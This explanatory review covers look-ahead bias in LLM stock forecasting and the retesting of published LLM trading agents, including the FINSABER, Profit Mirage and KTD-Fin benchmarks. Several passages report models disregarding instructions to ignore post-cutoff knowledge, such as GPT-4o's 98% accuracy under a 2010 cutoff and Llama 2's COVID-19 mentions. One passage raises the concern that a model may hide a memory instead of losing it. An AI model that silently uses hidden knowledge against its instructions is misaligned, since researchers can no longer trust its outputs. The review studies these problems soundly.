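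After the team applied the procedure to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other LLMs named the right company no more often than chance. Among the articles the models could not identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time, and both versions predicted returns about equally well.

The researchers treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, which would make the bias small. The bound holds only if the company's name doesn't otherwise make the predictions worse. If the name distracts the model and lowers the original text's score, as Glasserman and Lin found, the look-ahead bias can be larger than the measured difference.

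Neutering works less well on earnings calls, in which executives present a company's results to investors. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used it to mask the names, numbers, places and dates in a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, still identified the company, quarter and year. It recognised every neutered call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and more than 85% of those by Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. For Apple, it gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

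Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tried simpler masks on excerpts from 100 earnings calls. GPT-4 identified the company in 70% of the excerpts with only its name hidden, and in 61% with its products hidden too. Accuracy rose with the length of the excerpt, which probably explains much of the conflict with the news-article results. A ten-word headline contains few clues to the company once its name is hidden, while a call contains thousands of words about one business at one time. A mask for a trading agent has to hide even more, and KTD-Fin, a benchmark of Chinese stocks, disguises the names and dates of a whole market.

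### What models can recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested GPT-4o's memory directly by naming an economic series and a date and asking for the value. For dates before its cutoff, the model reproduced the S&P 500's exact closing level on some days and the unemployment rate to a tenth of a percentage point. It also recalled the prices of individual shares, most accurately for prominent companies and recent years.

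A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, as it did in about half of quarters. GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of quarters before the end of 2010 and 98.0% of quarters between then and its real training cutoff. The instruction clearly failed, since no forecaster gets 98% of such calls right. For quarters after the real cutoff, GPT-4o's accuracy was 40%, though this figure is rough because it covers only about eight quarters.

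Sarkar and Vafa found similar evidence using events that nobody could have foreseen. They gave Llama 2 the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. COVID-19 appeared in 12.2% of the answers, although the term did not exist when the calls took place. When the prompt told the model to consider only information available at the time of the call, 6.8% of the answers still mentioned it.

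They also gave Llama 2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in US House elections from 2014 to 2022. In races decided by 0.5% to 2%, which political scientists treat as close to coin tosses, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time.

These tests can prove that a model has used later information, but a model that passes may still have used it, because most leaks would not contain a telltale word such as "COVID-19". Llama 2 also mentioned supply chains, pandemics or disease outbreaks in 26.6% of its forecasts for 2020, compared with 19.7% for 2019, but none of those answers would look suspicious on its own.

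Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no test on years before a model's training cutoff can establish forecasting skill. A correct forecast could come from reasoning or from memory, and a wrong one doesn't rule out memory, because a model may forecast poorly when the prompt asks it to act as if it didn't know what happened next.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how much memory contributed to any particular backtest. GPT-4o's recall of the S&P 500 is weak evidence that an LLM remembers how a small company's shares moved the day after a director sold some.

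### From memory to forecast

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) tried to measure that contribution. They repeated the Lopez-Lira and Tang exercise on 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, using Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a cutoff of December 2023. The model rated each headline as good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1).

In a separate prompt without the headline, Gao and colleagues gave the model only the company's name, its ticker and the next trading day's date. They asked whether the share price went up or down that day, and the model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could read off the probability of each answer. They added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall score between 0 and 1.

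For example, in July 2020 the US government announced a $765 million loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients, and the shares rose as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name and that date, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up".

Gao and colleagues then estimate the regression

next-day return = a × signal + b × recall + c × (signal × recall) + company and date effects

The signal is the model's rating of the headline. The company and date effects absorb each company's average return and each day's market move. If memory helps the forecast, the signal should predict returns better where the recall score is high, so c should be positive.

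When the regression includes only the signal, each step up in the rating (from bad to neutral, or neutral to good) is associated with a 0.209% higher return the next day. In the full regression, a is 0.141 and c is 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64. A step up is therefore associated with a 0.141% higher return when the model recalls nothing and a 0.303% higher return when it is certain of the direction. Taken at face value, these figures imply that memory accounts for about a third of the signal's average effect, since 0.141 is about two-thirds of 0.209.

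In 2024, after the cutoff, the coefficient c is no longer significant (t = 1.06). This is weak evidence, because the recall score was below 0.0001 for every headline that year, so the regression had almost no variation to use. The drop in the average score, from about 0.88 in 2020 to practically zero in 2024, is more informative. But the model may simply have learned to answer "unknown" about any date after its cutoff.

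A high recall score also doesn't mean the memory is correct. When Gao and colleagues predict returns from the recalled direction alone, moving from "unknown" to a certain "up" raises the expected return by 0.264 percentage points. If the shares typically moved 2% a day, that corresponds to recalling the right direction only about 57% of the time. Kodak is an extreme case, and on most days the model seems to have remembered little or nothing.

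Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, raised several objections at a conference in May 2026:

- The recall score comes from a different prompt than the forecast. A model may be able to recall an outcome without using it when it rates a headline. Equally, a headline may trigger a memory that a bare date does not.
- Recall scores are likely to be high for large companies and in times of crisis, when headlines may predict returns better for other reasons.
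- The test can miss the worst contamination. If a model remembered some outcomes perfectly and gave sound forecasts for the rest, a one-point-higher forecast would go with a one-point-higher return in both groups, and c would be zero.

The second objection is the most serious for the estimate of a third. Share prices swung widely in 2020, so a correct reading of a headline earned a larger percentage return than in a quiet year, and 2020 also has the highest recall scores. The date effects remove the market's average move each day but not this larger return to a correct reading. Jingyu He suggests repeating the regression with recall scores for the wrong company or date, which should show no effect if memory is the cause. The June 2026 version of the paper claims only that a positive c indicates contamination under stated conditions. It no longer claims that the two always occur together.

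Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, provide better evidence that models use what they remember. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o with the same cutoff, to score the business sentiment of S&P 500 companies' earnings calls on a scale from −1 to 1. For a second set of scores, they added one sentence to the prompt saying that the score would later help predict the month's stock return. They then bought the fifth of companies with the highest scores and shorted the fifth with the lowest.

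| Average return per month | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose not stated | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Purpose stated | 1.552% | 2.269% |

Stating the purpose raised the return by 0.48 points a month before the cutoff and by almost nothing after it. The companies, months and transcripts are the same in both rows, so a change in the market can't explain the gap before the cutoff. The extra sentence most likely led the model to draw more on what it had learned about later returns, since merely reading more carefully should have helped after the cutoff too. There were only 15 months of data after the cutoff, but a regression comparing the two periods also shows a significant difference in the effect.

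Discussing whether sentiment predicts returns earlier in the same conversation had nearly as strong an effect as stating the purpose. Telling the model to avoid hindsight weakened the effect but did not remove it. This matters for headline studies, because asking whether news is good or bad for the stock price also states the purpose. Such a prompt does no harm for news after the training cutoff, but it may be the worst choice for news before it.

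### The remedies and their costs

Researchers can manage leakage by choosing their model and research design carefully, according to Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan in *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using LLMs in economics. Each way of doing so has a drawback.

Testing only on data from after the cutoff leaves a short sample, which has to start over with every new model. Sarkar and Vafa point out that comparing results before and after the cutoff does not measure memory either. In both of the last two studies, the signal was about twice as strong after the cutoff as before it. Memory is unlikely to have weakened the earlier forecasts that much, so probably the later months were easier to predict or the later forecasts were luckier.

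Masking a company's name keeps the long history but also removes useful context. In an example from Sarkar and Vafa, the phrase "slow and steady" might mean different things in a manufacturer's earnings call and a technology company's. Even a model that can't identify the company may still remember how its industry fared.

A model trained only on text from before the test period cannot recall what happened later, provided that nobody selected the text with hindsight. Sarkar and Vafa warn that training on news only about companies that survived until today would make small companies look safer than they were. Sarkar developed StoriesLM, a family of models that are each trained only on text from before a different cutoff date.

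Date-limited models are much smaller than commercial ones, because developers have to train a new one for each cutoff and less text exists from earlier years. Gao and colleagues cite one with 4 billion parameters, while the model they tested has 70 billion. A smaller model may be good enough for headlines, since the much smaller BART-Large did well in Lopez-Lira and Tang's comparison.

Some researchers try instead to suppress a large model's memory while it answers. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy train two small models, one on the information to forget and one on the information to keep, and use them to adjust the large model's word probabilities. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) search for a prompt that brings out a model's memories, then use it to counteract them when the model makes a forecast. Neither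 method requires retraining the large model. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to forgetting techniques in general because a model may have learned to hide a memory rather than lose it, and no one can tell which from its answers alone.

### What is left of the headline evidence

Memory of the outcome does not explain Lopez-Lira and Tang's main result, because the returns came after GPT-4's cutoff. Other researchers have found similar effects after the cutoffs of other models. In Gao and colleagues' 2024 data, each one-step increase in the rating is associated with a 0.436% higher return the next day (t-statistic 6.47). Trading on Glasserman and Lin's original headlines also made money after GPT-3.5's cutoff, but the evidence is weaker. The averages and standard deviations of the returns imply t-statistics of about 2.0 for the web collection and 1.3 for Thomson Reuters. None of these figures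 include trading costs.

Results from before the cutoff should be discounted by an amount that depends on what the model had to remember. The studies disagree partly because they examine different things. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found near-perfect recall of famous numbers that thousands of articles repeat. Engelberg and colleagues studied ordinary company news and found that hiding the company's identity barely changed the sentiment. Gao and colleagues' estimate of about a third averages days with strong recall and days with none, and part of it may reflect the turbulence of 2020.

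The whole-market study by Chen and colleagues is more vulnerable to memorization than the single-stock studies. Nearly all of its front pages predate GPT-3.5's cutoff, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o can date major front-page headlines almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 may be worse at this, but a model that can date a front page to October 2008 can associate it with a falling market without any forecasting skill.

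Backtests of trading agents on well-known shares are vulnerable to the same problem. For instance, FinCon's developers considered only companies with heavy news coverage, whose share prices a model is most likely to remember.

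## Published trading agents retested over two decades: FINSABER

Developers tested the best-known trading agents of 2023 and 2024 on a few famous stocks for three to eight months and reported large gains over the market. Other researchers have rerun some of these agents on more stocks and in other years. The longest retest, FINSABER, covers two decades, over which the agents did worse than an investor who held the same stocks.

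### FinMem and TradingAgents

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FinMem*, built an agent that trades one stock at a time and keeps notes on what it reads. It stores summaries of news stories in a shallow layer of memory, quarterly reports in an intermediate layer and annual reports in a deep one. Each day the program retrieves the five highest-scoring notes from each layer. The model reads them along with recent price movements and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The score of a note is

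score = recency + relevance + importance

Recency is e^(−age/Q), where Q is 14 days for news, 90 for quarterly reports and 365 for annual reports. After 30 days, recency is 0.12 for a news story and 0.92 for an annual report. Relevance measures how closely a note matches the day's question. Importance starts at a random value, which tends to be higher in deeper layers, and fades with age. Notes that contribute to profitable trades gain importance and can move to a deeper layer.

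Yu and colleagues tested FinMem with GPT-4-Turbo from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023 on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon, Microsoft and Coinbase, which were among the companies with the most news. They reported a return of 61.8% on Tesla, whose shares lost 18.6%, and 35.0% on Coinbase, whose shares lost 30.0%. FinMem beat buy-and-hold by only 0.9 percentage points on Netflix.

The highest Sharpe ratio, 2.68 on Tesla, implies a t-statistic of only about 1.9 because the test was so short. The ratio also benefits from the risk setting, which Yu and colleagues chose by looking at returns in the test period. In a separate trial on Tesla in the second half of 2022, the three settings returned 54.7%, −12.5% and −19.4%, so this choice could turn a loss into a large profit. Recall of training data may also have helped, since OpenAI gives GPT-4-Turbo's cutoff as April 2023, the month the test ended.

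Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *TradingAgents*, instead divided the work among LLM agents that play the roles of staff at a trading firm. Four analysts write reports on the company's accounts, investor sentiment, the news and the price chart. Two researchers debate whether to buy, and a facilitator picks the winning side. A trader then proposes an order, three risk managers (one bold, one neutral, one cautious) debate it, and a fund manager makes the final decision. One decision takes 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 to other tools. To limit the expense, Xiao, Sun and colleagues tested only January to March 2024.

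| Stock | Buy-and-hold return | TradingAgents return | TradingAgents Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −5.2% | 26.6% | 8.21 |
| Google | 7.8% | 24.4% | 6.39 |
| Amazon | 17.1% | 23.2% | 5.60 |

The Sharpe ratio of 8.21 surprised Xiao and colleagues, who checked the trades for errors and concluded that the agent had met few setbacks in those months. A single lucky run is not a convincing explanation, because the ratio implies a t-statistic of about 4.1. Memory of the test period isn't either, because OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff for the main models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

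The remaining explanations are faults in the simulation or a favourable choice of stocks or settings. At least one calculation is wrong. The paper gives the annualised return on Apple as 30.5%, but 26.6% in three months compounds to about 157% a year. The one-year reproduction on five stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs, which suggests that the original result was far from typical.

### How FINSABER works

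Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER to test agents on more stocks over more years. The February 2026 version reruns FinMem and FinAgent, whose code is public, but not TradingAgents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), FinAgent combines prices, charts, news and expert analyses, and reviews its past decisions as it trades. FinAgent's developers had tested it on six assets for six months.

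Li, Kim and colleagues first repeat FinMem's original test on four of its five stocks. They then run both agents on the same four stocks from 2004 to 2024, starting later for companies whose shares began trading after 2004. Finally, they have the agents trade a wider set of companies, chosen each year from the S&P 500's members at the time. This set includes companies that later left the stock exchange, whereas choosing from today's members would have left out most of the companies that failed.

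FINSABER selects stocks in four ways: five at random, those with the largest recent price rises, those with the lowest volatility, and those that score highest on a formula from FinCon. The formula multiplies a stock's past Sharpe ratio by one minus its average correlation with other stocks. Over the two decades, each method picks between 63 and 91 different companies, and the four methods together pick more than 100.

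In the wider test, an agent can use up to two years of earlier data to prepare, then trades each stock separately for a year. It can hold the stock or cash but can't sell short. The results are averages over all the stocks and years, not the returns of one combined portfolio. The long tests use GPT-4o-mini to limit costs, and even with this cheap model the wider test cost about $700.

The trading cost is a broker's commission of $0.0049 per share, with a minimum of $0.99 per order. On a $10,000 order in a $100 stock, the minimum applies and comes to about 1 basis point, compared with a flat 5 basis points in Wang's benchmark.

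### From four stocks to a hundred

The original six months already look different in the rerun. The table compares Sharpe ratios.

| Stock | Buy-and-hold | FinMem as published | FinMem with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −0.34 | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Netflix | 1.33 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
| Microsoft | 0.97 | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

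FinMem still beats buy-and-hold on three of the four stocks with GPT-4o-mini, but only on Tesla with GPT-4o, a larger model. Differences this large and inconsistent between two related models suggest that much of the result is noise.

The reruns don't exactly reproduce the published conditions, since neither uses GPT-4-Turbo. FinMem's original return formula multiplies each day's price change by the agent's action, which suggests that a sell counted as a short position, whereas in FINSABER a sell only moves the account into cash. This difference could explain some of the lost profit on a falling stock like Tesla.

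Several of the developers of FinCon, a team of agents, had also worked on FinMem. In a test of eight stocks over eight months, they reported that FinCon returned 82.9% on Tesla. They also ran FinMem for comparison, and it returned −22.0% on Microsoft, against 23.3% in its own paper, although the two test periods differ by only about two months. Li, Kim and colleagues cite this as evidence that a slightly longer test can overturn a result. More likely, the two runs had already diverged before the extra two months, through different settings or chance. Microsoft's shares rose in those months, so FinMem would have had to lose more than a third of its value on a rising stock for the longer test to explain the difference.

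Over the longer history, FinMem earned 42.2% a year on Tesla, against 37.8% for buy-and-hold, with almost the same Sharpe ratio (0.64 against 0.63). On Netflix it earned 12.6% against 23.9%. It also trailed buy-and-hold on Amazon and Microsoft by statistically significant margins.

These four companies all grew enormously, which flatters buy-and-hold. The wider set is a fairer test.

| Strategy | Random stocks: yearly return | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
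|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| ATR band | 5.1% | 0.23 | 4.3% | 0.20 |
| XGBoost | 3.1% | −0.06 | 6.1% | 0.09 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

ARIMA is a decades-old statistical method, used here to forecast a price from its last few daily changes. The ATR band is a fixed trading rule based on a stock's usual daily price range, and XGBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Four programs that learn to trade by trial and error had Sharpe ratios between 0.09 and 0.20 on these two sets of stocks. On the random stocks, no strategy had a higher Sharpe ratio than buy-and-hold, so the failure to beat it was not specific to FinMem and FinAgent.

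FinAgent returned 14.0% a year on recent winners, the highest return in the table, but its Sharpe ratio was only 0.10. A few very large gains can raise an average return without raising the average Sharpe ratio much. On the low-volatility stocks, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.24, compared with 0.70 for buy-and-hold.

FINSABER's accounting also puts active strategies at a slight disadvantage. Cash earns nothing in its return formula, but its Sharpe ratio deducts a risk-free rate of 3% a year. An agent that spends half its time in cash therefore misses about 1.5 percentage points of interest a year. Adding that interest would raise FinMem's Sharpe ratio on the random stocks by about 0.07, far less than the 0.57 it needs to catch up.

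Low market exposure matters more. On the recent winners, FinMem had a beta of 0.52 and FinAgent 0.76, so both missed part of the market's long rise. Their alphas were −1.3% and 6.6% a year, and neither was statistically significant, so the agents showed no detectable skill. But much of their shortfall against buy-and-hold came from holding cash rather than picking the wrong days. FinMem also traded too much, and its commissions were five to nine times as high as FinAgent's.

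Li, Kim and colleagues then sort the years by how the S&P 500 did. They call a year a bull market if the index rose by at least 20%, a bear market if it fell by at least 20%, and a sideways market otherwise.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio in bull years | Sharpe ratio in bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The FINSABER paper concludes that the agents are too cautious when the market rises and too bold when it falls. The betas support the claim about rising markets. There is little evidence for the claim about falling markets, because 2008 appears to be the only year that meets the paper's definition of a bear market. The index fell by just under 20% in 2022, so that year appears to fall just short.

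### Does a failure with hindsight count for more?

GPT-4o-mini's training data runs to October 2023, so it could cover nearly all of the years in the test. Li, Kim and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because any memory of how the shares had moved should have helped the agents, yet they still did worse than buy-and-hold.

The argument holds only if a model's knowledge of later events never hurts it. But Glasserman and Lin found that trading on GPT-3.5's headline ratings earned 3 to 6 basis points a day more when they hid the company's name. Over a year, that difference adds up to several percentage points, about as much as FinMem's shortfall on the random stocks. Their portfolios traded on headlines and turned over daily, so the figure may not apply to FinMem, but it is large enough that distraction could be part of the explanation.

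Memory may also have given the agents little help. Models recall prices best for famous companies and recent years, so they probably recall less about randomly chosen members of the S&P 500 in 2006. Even when a model's training data covers an event, an agent may not act on that knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's training data surely covered the 2008 crash, yet FinMem's account in the tractor maker Deere fell nearly 75% from its peak. If the model made no use of such knowledge, the test is an ordinary backtest, and failing it is no stronger evidence against the agent than failing any other backtest.

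The result also may not extend to larger models or other agent designs. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. Li, Kim and colleagues say that larger models are not reliably better, but their direct comparison covers only two models, four stocks and six months. They also ran the agents largely as originally designed. FinMem's design suits companies with a constant flow of news, and it chooses only between buying, selling and holding a single stock. S&P 500 stocks are a hard test in any case, since Lopez-Lira and Tang's headline-based strategy earned nothing on the largest companies either.

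FINSABER is therefore good evidence that the published gains of FinMem and FinAgent do not extend to other stocks and years, but much weaker evidence about newer models or better-designed agents.

### Before and after the cutoff: Profit Mirage

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested for the effect of memory by comparing agents' returns before and after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model they all used. The agents were FinMem, FinAgent, FinCon, TradingAgents and QuantAgent, and they traded stocks in the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The market rose by 13.8% in the period before the cutoff (the middle two quarters of 2021) and by 13.4% in the period after it (the second half of 2024).

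Every agent did worse after the cutoff, with total returns 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem) lower and Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. One would expect this if memory had inflated the earlier returns, but two half-years with the same market return can still differ in which stocks rose and how steadily.

Li, Zeng and colleagues go further and describe the returns after the cutoff as statistically zero, but their own later results don't fit that description. From July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents beat buy-and-hold on all six assets they tested. It gained 12.9% on Apple, whose shares fell 3.4%, and 106.0% on Tesla, whose shares rose 57.9%. One year and six assets are too few to establish skill, however. Li, Zeng and colleagues also promote their own competing system, FactFin, which has the highest return on every asset, so they had a reason to emphasise the other agents' weaknesses.

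In another experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues altered what the agents read about ten well-known stocks between January 2022 and June 2023. They changed or removed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random sequences, and altered technical indicators. FinMem still gave the same prediction 82% of the time, and TradingAgents 69%. The researchers take this as proof that the agents recite memorised outcomes.

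A simpler explanation is that the agents mostly give the same answer regardless of their inputs. If an agent ignored its inputs and randomly answered "hold" 90% of the time, "buy" 5% and "sell" 5%, two of its answers would match about 82% of the time without any memory. The experiment shows that the agents respond weakly to new information, which is a flaw in a trader. To link this to memory, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment on dates after the cutoff and find that the agents respond more strongly.

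Their evidence that the models could have memorized the period is better. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 averaged 85% when asked for share prices on particular dates, with full marks for answers within 1% and half marks for answers within 3%.

### What the original papers left out

FINSABER reran only two agents, so readers have to rely on the original papers for the rest. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues reviewed how well 18 of these papers document their tests. They rated whether each paper documented six points adequately, partially or not at all, which makes 108 judgments. Some of these were "not applicable" because two papers describe market simulators and two only propose a design.

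| What the paper should document | Papers judged | Adequate | Partial | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each input became available and when orders were filled | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model may have known from training | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the stocks were chosen, including treatment of delisted ones | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Commission and at least one other trading cost | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
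| How settings were chosen, and variation across at least three runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for different market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain. In their text, Xu and colleagues name only four adequate papers and rate FinCon and a system called TiMi as partial.

Half of the papers, including FinMem, FinCon and TradingAgents, give no information on trading costs, in line with Zhang's larger audit. The papers that mention costs cover different kinds. MarketSenseAI, a stock-picking system, deducts 5 basis points per trade, while HedgeAgents reports what its system costs to run.

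Execution timing can be just as important. All 14 papers explain some of it, but none covers every type of input.

The partial marks for repeated runs also don't show whether a paper accounted for choosing the best of several versions. FinMem's developers averaged five runs, but all five used the risk setting that had already performed best. Xu and colleagues found no paper that adjusted its results for the number of versions tried.

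They chose the 18 papers by hand and refined the criteria as they went, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. The standard is also strict, since a paper generally has to meet a criterion in every relevant experiment to count as adequate. A low mark means a reader can't check the result, and some developers may have taken precautions they did not report.

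## Chinese stocks with names and dates hidden: KTD-Fin

FINSABER's agents were shown real company names and traded in years covered by GPT-4o-mini's training data, so it is unclear whether memory helped or hurt them. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced KTD-Fin, a benchmark that hides the names and dates. It also splits each agent's return into parts due to the market, to styles such as momentum, and to the choice of individual stocks. Eight of ten leading models from early 2026 made money, but stock selection added to the return of only one, and that contribution was close to zero.

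### The market and the masks

The agents trade the stocks in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each agent starts with 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and makes a decision every trading day. It receives prices, trading volumes and indicators calculated from them, but no news, company accounts or analysts' reports.

The opening prompt describes only the account and the rules, so the agent has to fetch market data itself. Six tools let it read the state of the market, screen stocks, look up one stock's history, compare several stocks, review its portfolio and check a draft order against the rules. It can call them any number of times before it submits its orders, and it gives a short reason for each order.

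The simulator follows Chinese trading rules. An agent can't sell short, and it can't sell a share until the day after buying it. Orders fill at the next day's opening price, and buying costs 5 basis points while selling costs 15. Chinese exchanges also limit a share's daily price move to 10% for most companies and 20% for those on two growth boards. When a stock opens at its upper limit, hardly anyone is willing to sell, so the simulator rejects orders to buy it. Otherwise, an agent that chased fast-rising stocks could record purchases that no real investor could have made.

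Zhu and colleagues built four levels of masking. The reasons in the table come from one model, Step-3.5-Flash.

| Level | Ticker | Date | Part of a reason for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | "liquor leader" (the distiller Kweichow Moutai) |
| Stock-blind | Hidden | Real | "valuation is now elevated" |
| Date-blind | Real | Hidden | "rare-earth sector" |
| Blinded | Hidden | Hidden | A 27.4% gain over 20 days, with low volatility |

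KTD-Fin replaces hidden tickers with labels such as asset_0042 and hidden dates with day numbers. When the agent uses a tool to look up asset_0042, the program finds the real stock and replaces its name with the label in the reply. The labels stay the same throughout a run but change between runs. The program doesn't alter returns or volatilities.

### What a name adds

Zhu and colleagues tested all four levels on Step-3.5-Flash, a model from Stepfun, where several of them work. When the model could see the ticker of the oil company PetroChina, it called the stock a "defensive blue-chip" and bought more, although price data can't show whether a company is a blue chip. They report that when the prompt had the same numbers but hid the tickers, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases.

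Their other results suggest that the prompts in those 25 cases contained no prices. Masked agents traded whenever they had price data, as the last row of the table above shows. The refusals match a separate setting called memory-only, in which the model receives a list of tickers or labels and no market data. The model bought stocks when given real tickers, with a median loss of 0.16%, but kept everything in cash when given only labels, which was sensible because it had no basis for preferring one label to another. The experiment therefore shows that names alone are enough to make a model trade, but not that a model with price data needs them.

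Another of their examples is doubtful. The model justified buying the chipmaker SMIC partly by its "Oct-18 limit-up move", and Zhu and colleagues argue that it could not have found this date in the price data. But the model's sentence also cites a 20-day gain of 108%, which places the decision shortly after 18 October 2024, so the recent price history would have included the jump and its real date.

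Names affected the models' returns less than their reasons for trading. Zhu and colleagues compared named and masked runs in ten periods of about 43 trading days each. With access to the tools, Step-3.5-Flash had a median return of −2.11% with names and −1.83% without. Three other models did slightly worse without names. In the table, turnover is the total value of a year's purchases and sales divided by the value of the account.

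| Model | Return with names | Return masked | Turnover with names | Turnover masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 | 73.5 |

The drop of 1.0 to 1.3 points could mean that masking removed an unfair advantage from memory, but trading costs are a simpler explanation for most of Claude's drop. Claude traded more than three times as much with the names hidden, and at an average cost of 10 basis points, the extra trades cost about 0.9 points over 43 days. With only ten periods, the gaps for the other two models could be due to chance.

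### Whether the mask holds

Masking is useful only if the models can't work out which stocks they are trading. To check this, Zhu and colleagues tested the ten models that later traded. They showed each model the masked output of three tools for 200 combinations of stock and date. For each combination, the model gave five guesses at the ticker and one at the date.

| What the model had to get right | Best model | Random guessing |
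|---|---|---|
| Ticker, first guess | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Ticker, any of five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Date, to within 7 trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Ticker in five guesses and date within 7 days | 1.5% | 0.0% |

A model must identify both the stock and the date to remember how the share moved next. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified both in only 1.5% of cases. The masking worked much better here than in the earlier memory tests on earnings calls, where GPT-4o could often name the company and the quarter.

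A model that recognised only the date could still have profited. The CSI 300 rose 24% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, so the model could have held any broad set of shares during those weeks. GLM-5.1 guessed the date correctly about eight times as often as chance. An agent in a long run may also get more clues than this check provided, because it can follow the same labels for 548 trading days and sees the index's return since the start. However, any such recognition seems to have helped little, since the two models best at guessing dates, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished ninth and seventh on return.

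### Splitting a return into three parts

Zhu and colleagues split the returns with a method modelled on Barra, a family of factor models that investment firms use to explain their results. The Barra method compares all the stocks with one another on each day, whereas a simple factor regression compares one portfolio's returns with the market's over many days.

The first step is to estimate what each characteristic of a stock earned that day:

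stock's return = common return + sum of (exposure × factor return) + remainder

The common return is what an average stock earned. An exposure is how many standard deviations a stock is from the average on one characteristic, using only data from before that day. KTD-Fin has nine factors, including momentum over the past year, recent volatility, how easily the shares trade, and how close the price is to its 52-week high.

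The second step adds up these pieces for the stocks the agent held. Suppose that on one day the common return is 0.5% and each standard deviation of momentum adds 0.3%. A fully invested account holds stocks that average two standard deviations above the norm on momentum and are otherwise typical. Its expected gain is 1.1%, with 0.5 points from the market and 0.6 from style. If the account gained 1.0%, its selection alpha is −0.1 points, because its stocks did slightly worse than others with the same momentum.

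Claude Opus 4.7 returned 58.8% in total over the whole period. The market contributed 35.0 percentage points, style 16.6 and selection 0.2, which add up to 51.8 rather than 58.8.

Most of the gap comes from compounding. An account that gains 10% on two days in a row is up 21%, while the daily gains add up to 20%. Claude's total return and Sharpe ratio imply that its daily returns add up to about 53 percentage points. The rest of the gap is probably there because the 58.8% comes from the median of several runs, while the three parts are averages across runs. Compounding can also make the total return lower than the sum of the daily returns, since a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves an account down 1%. GLM-5.1's parts add up to +5.1 even though its total return was −3.6%.

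### Two rankings

The table lists the ten models by total return. Buying and holding the CSI 300 returned 36.9%.

| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Selection alpha | Sum of parts | Rank by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 | 3 |
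| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | 51.8 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | +29.6 | +26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 | 4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | +29.5 | +17.5 | −13.7 | 33.3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | +38.3 | +23.6 | −38.5 | 23.4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 | 18.6 | 8 |
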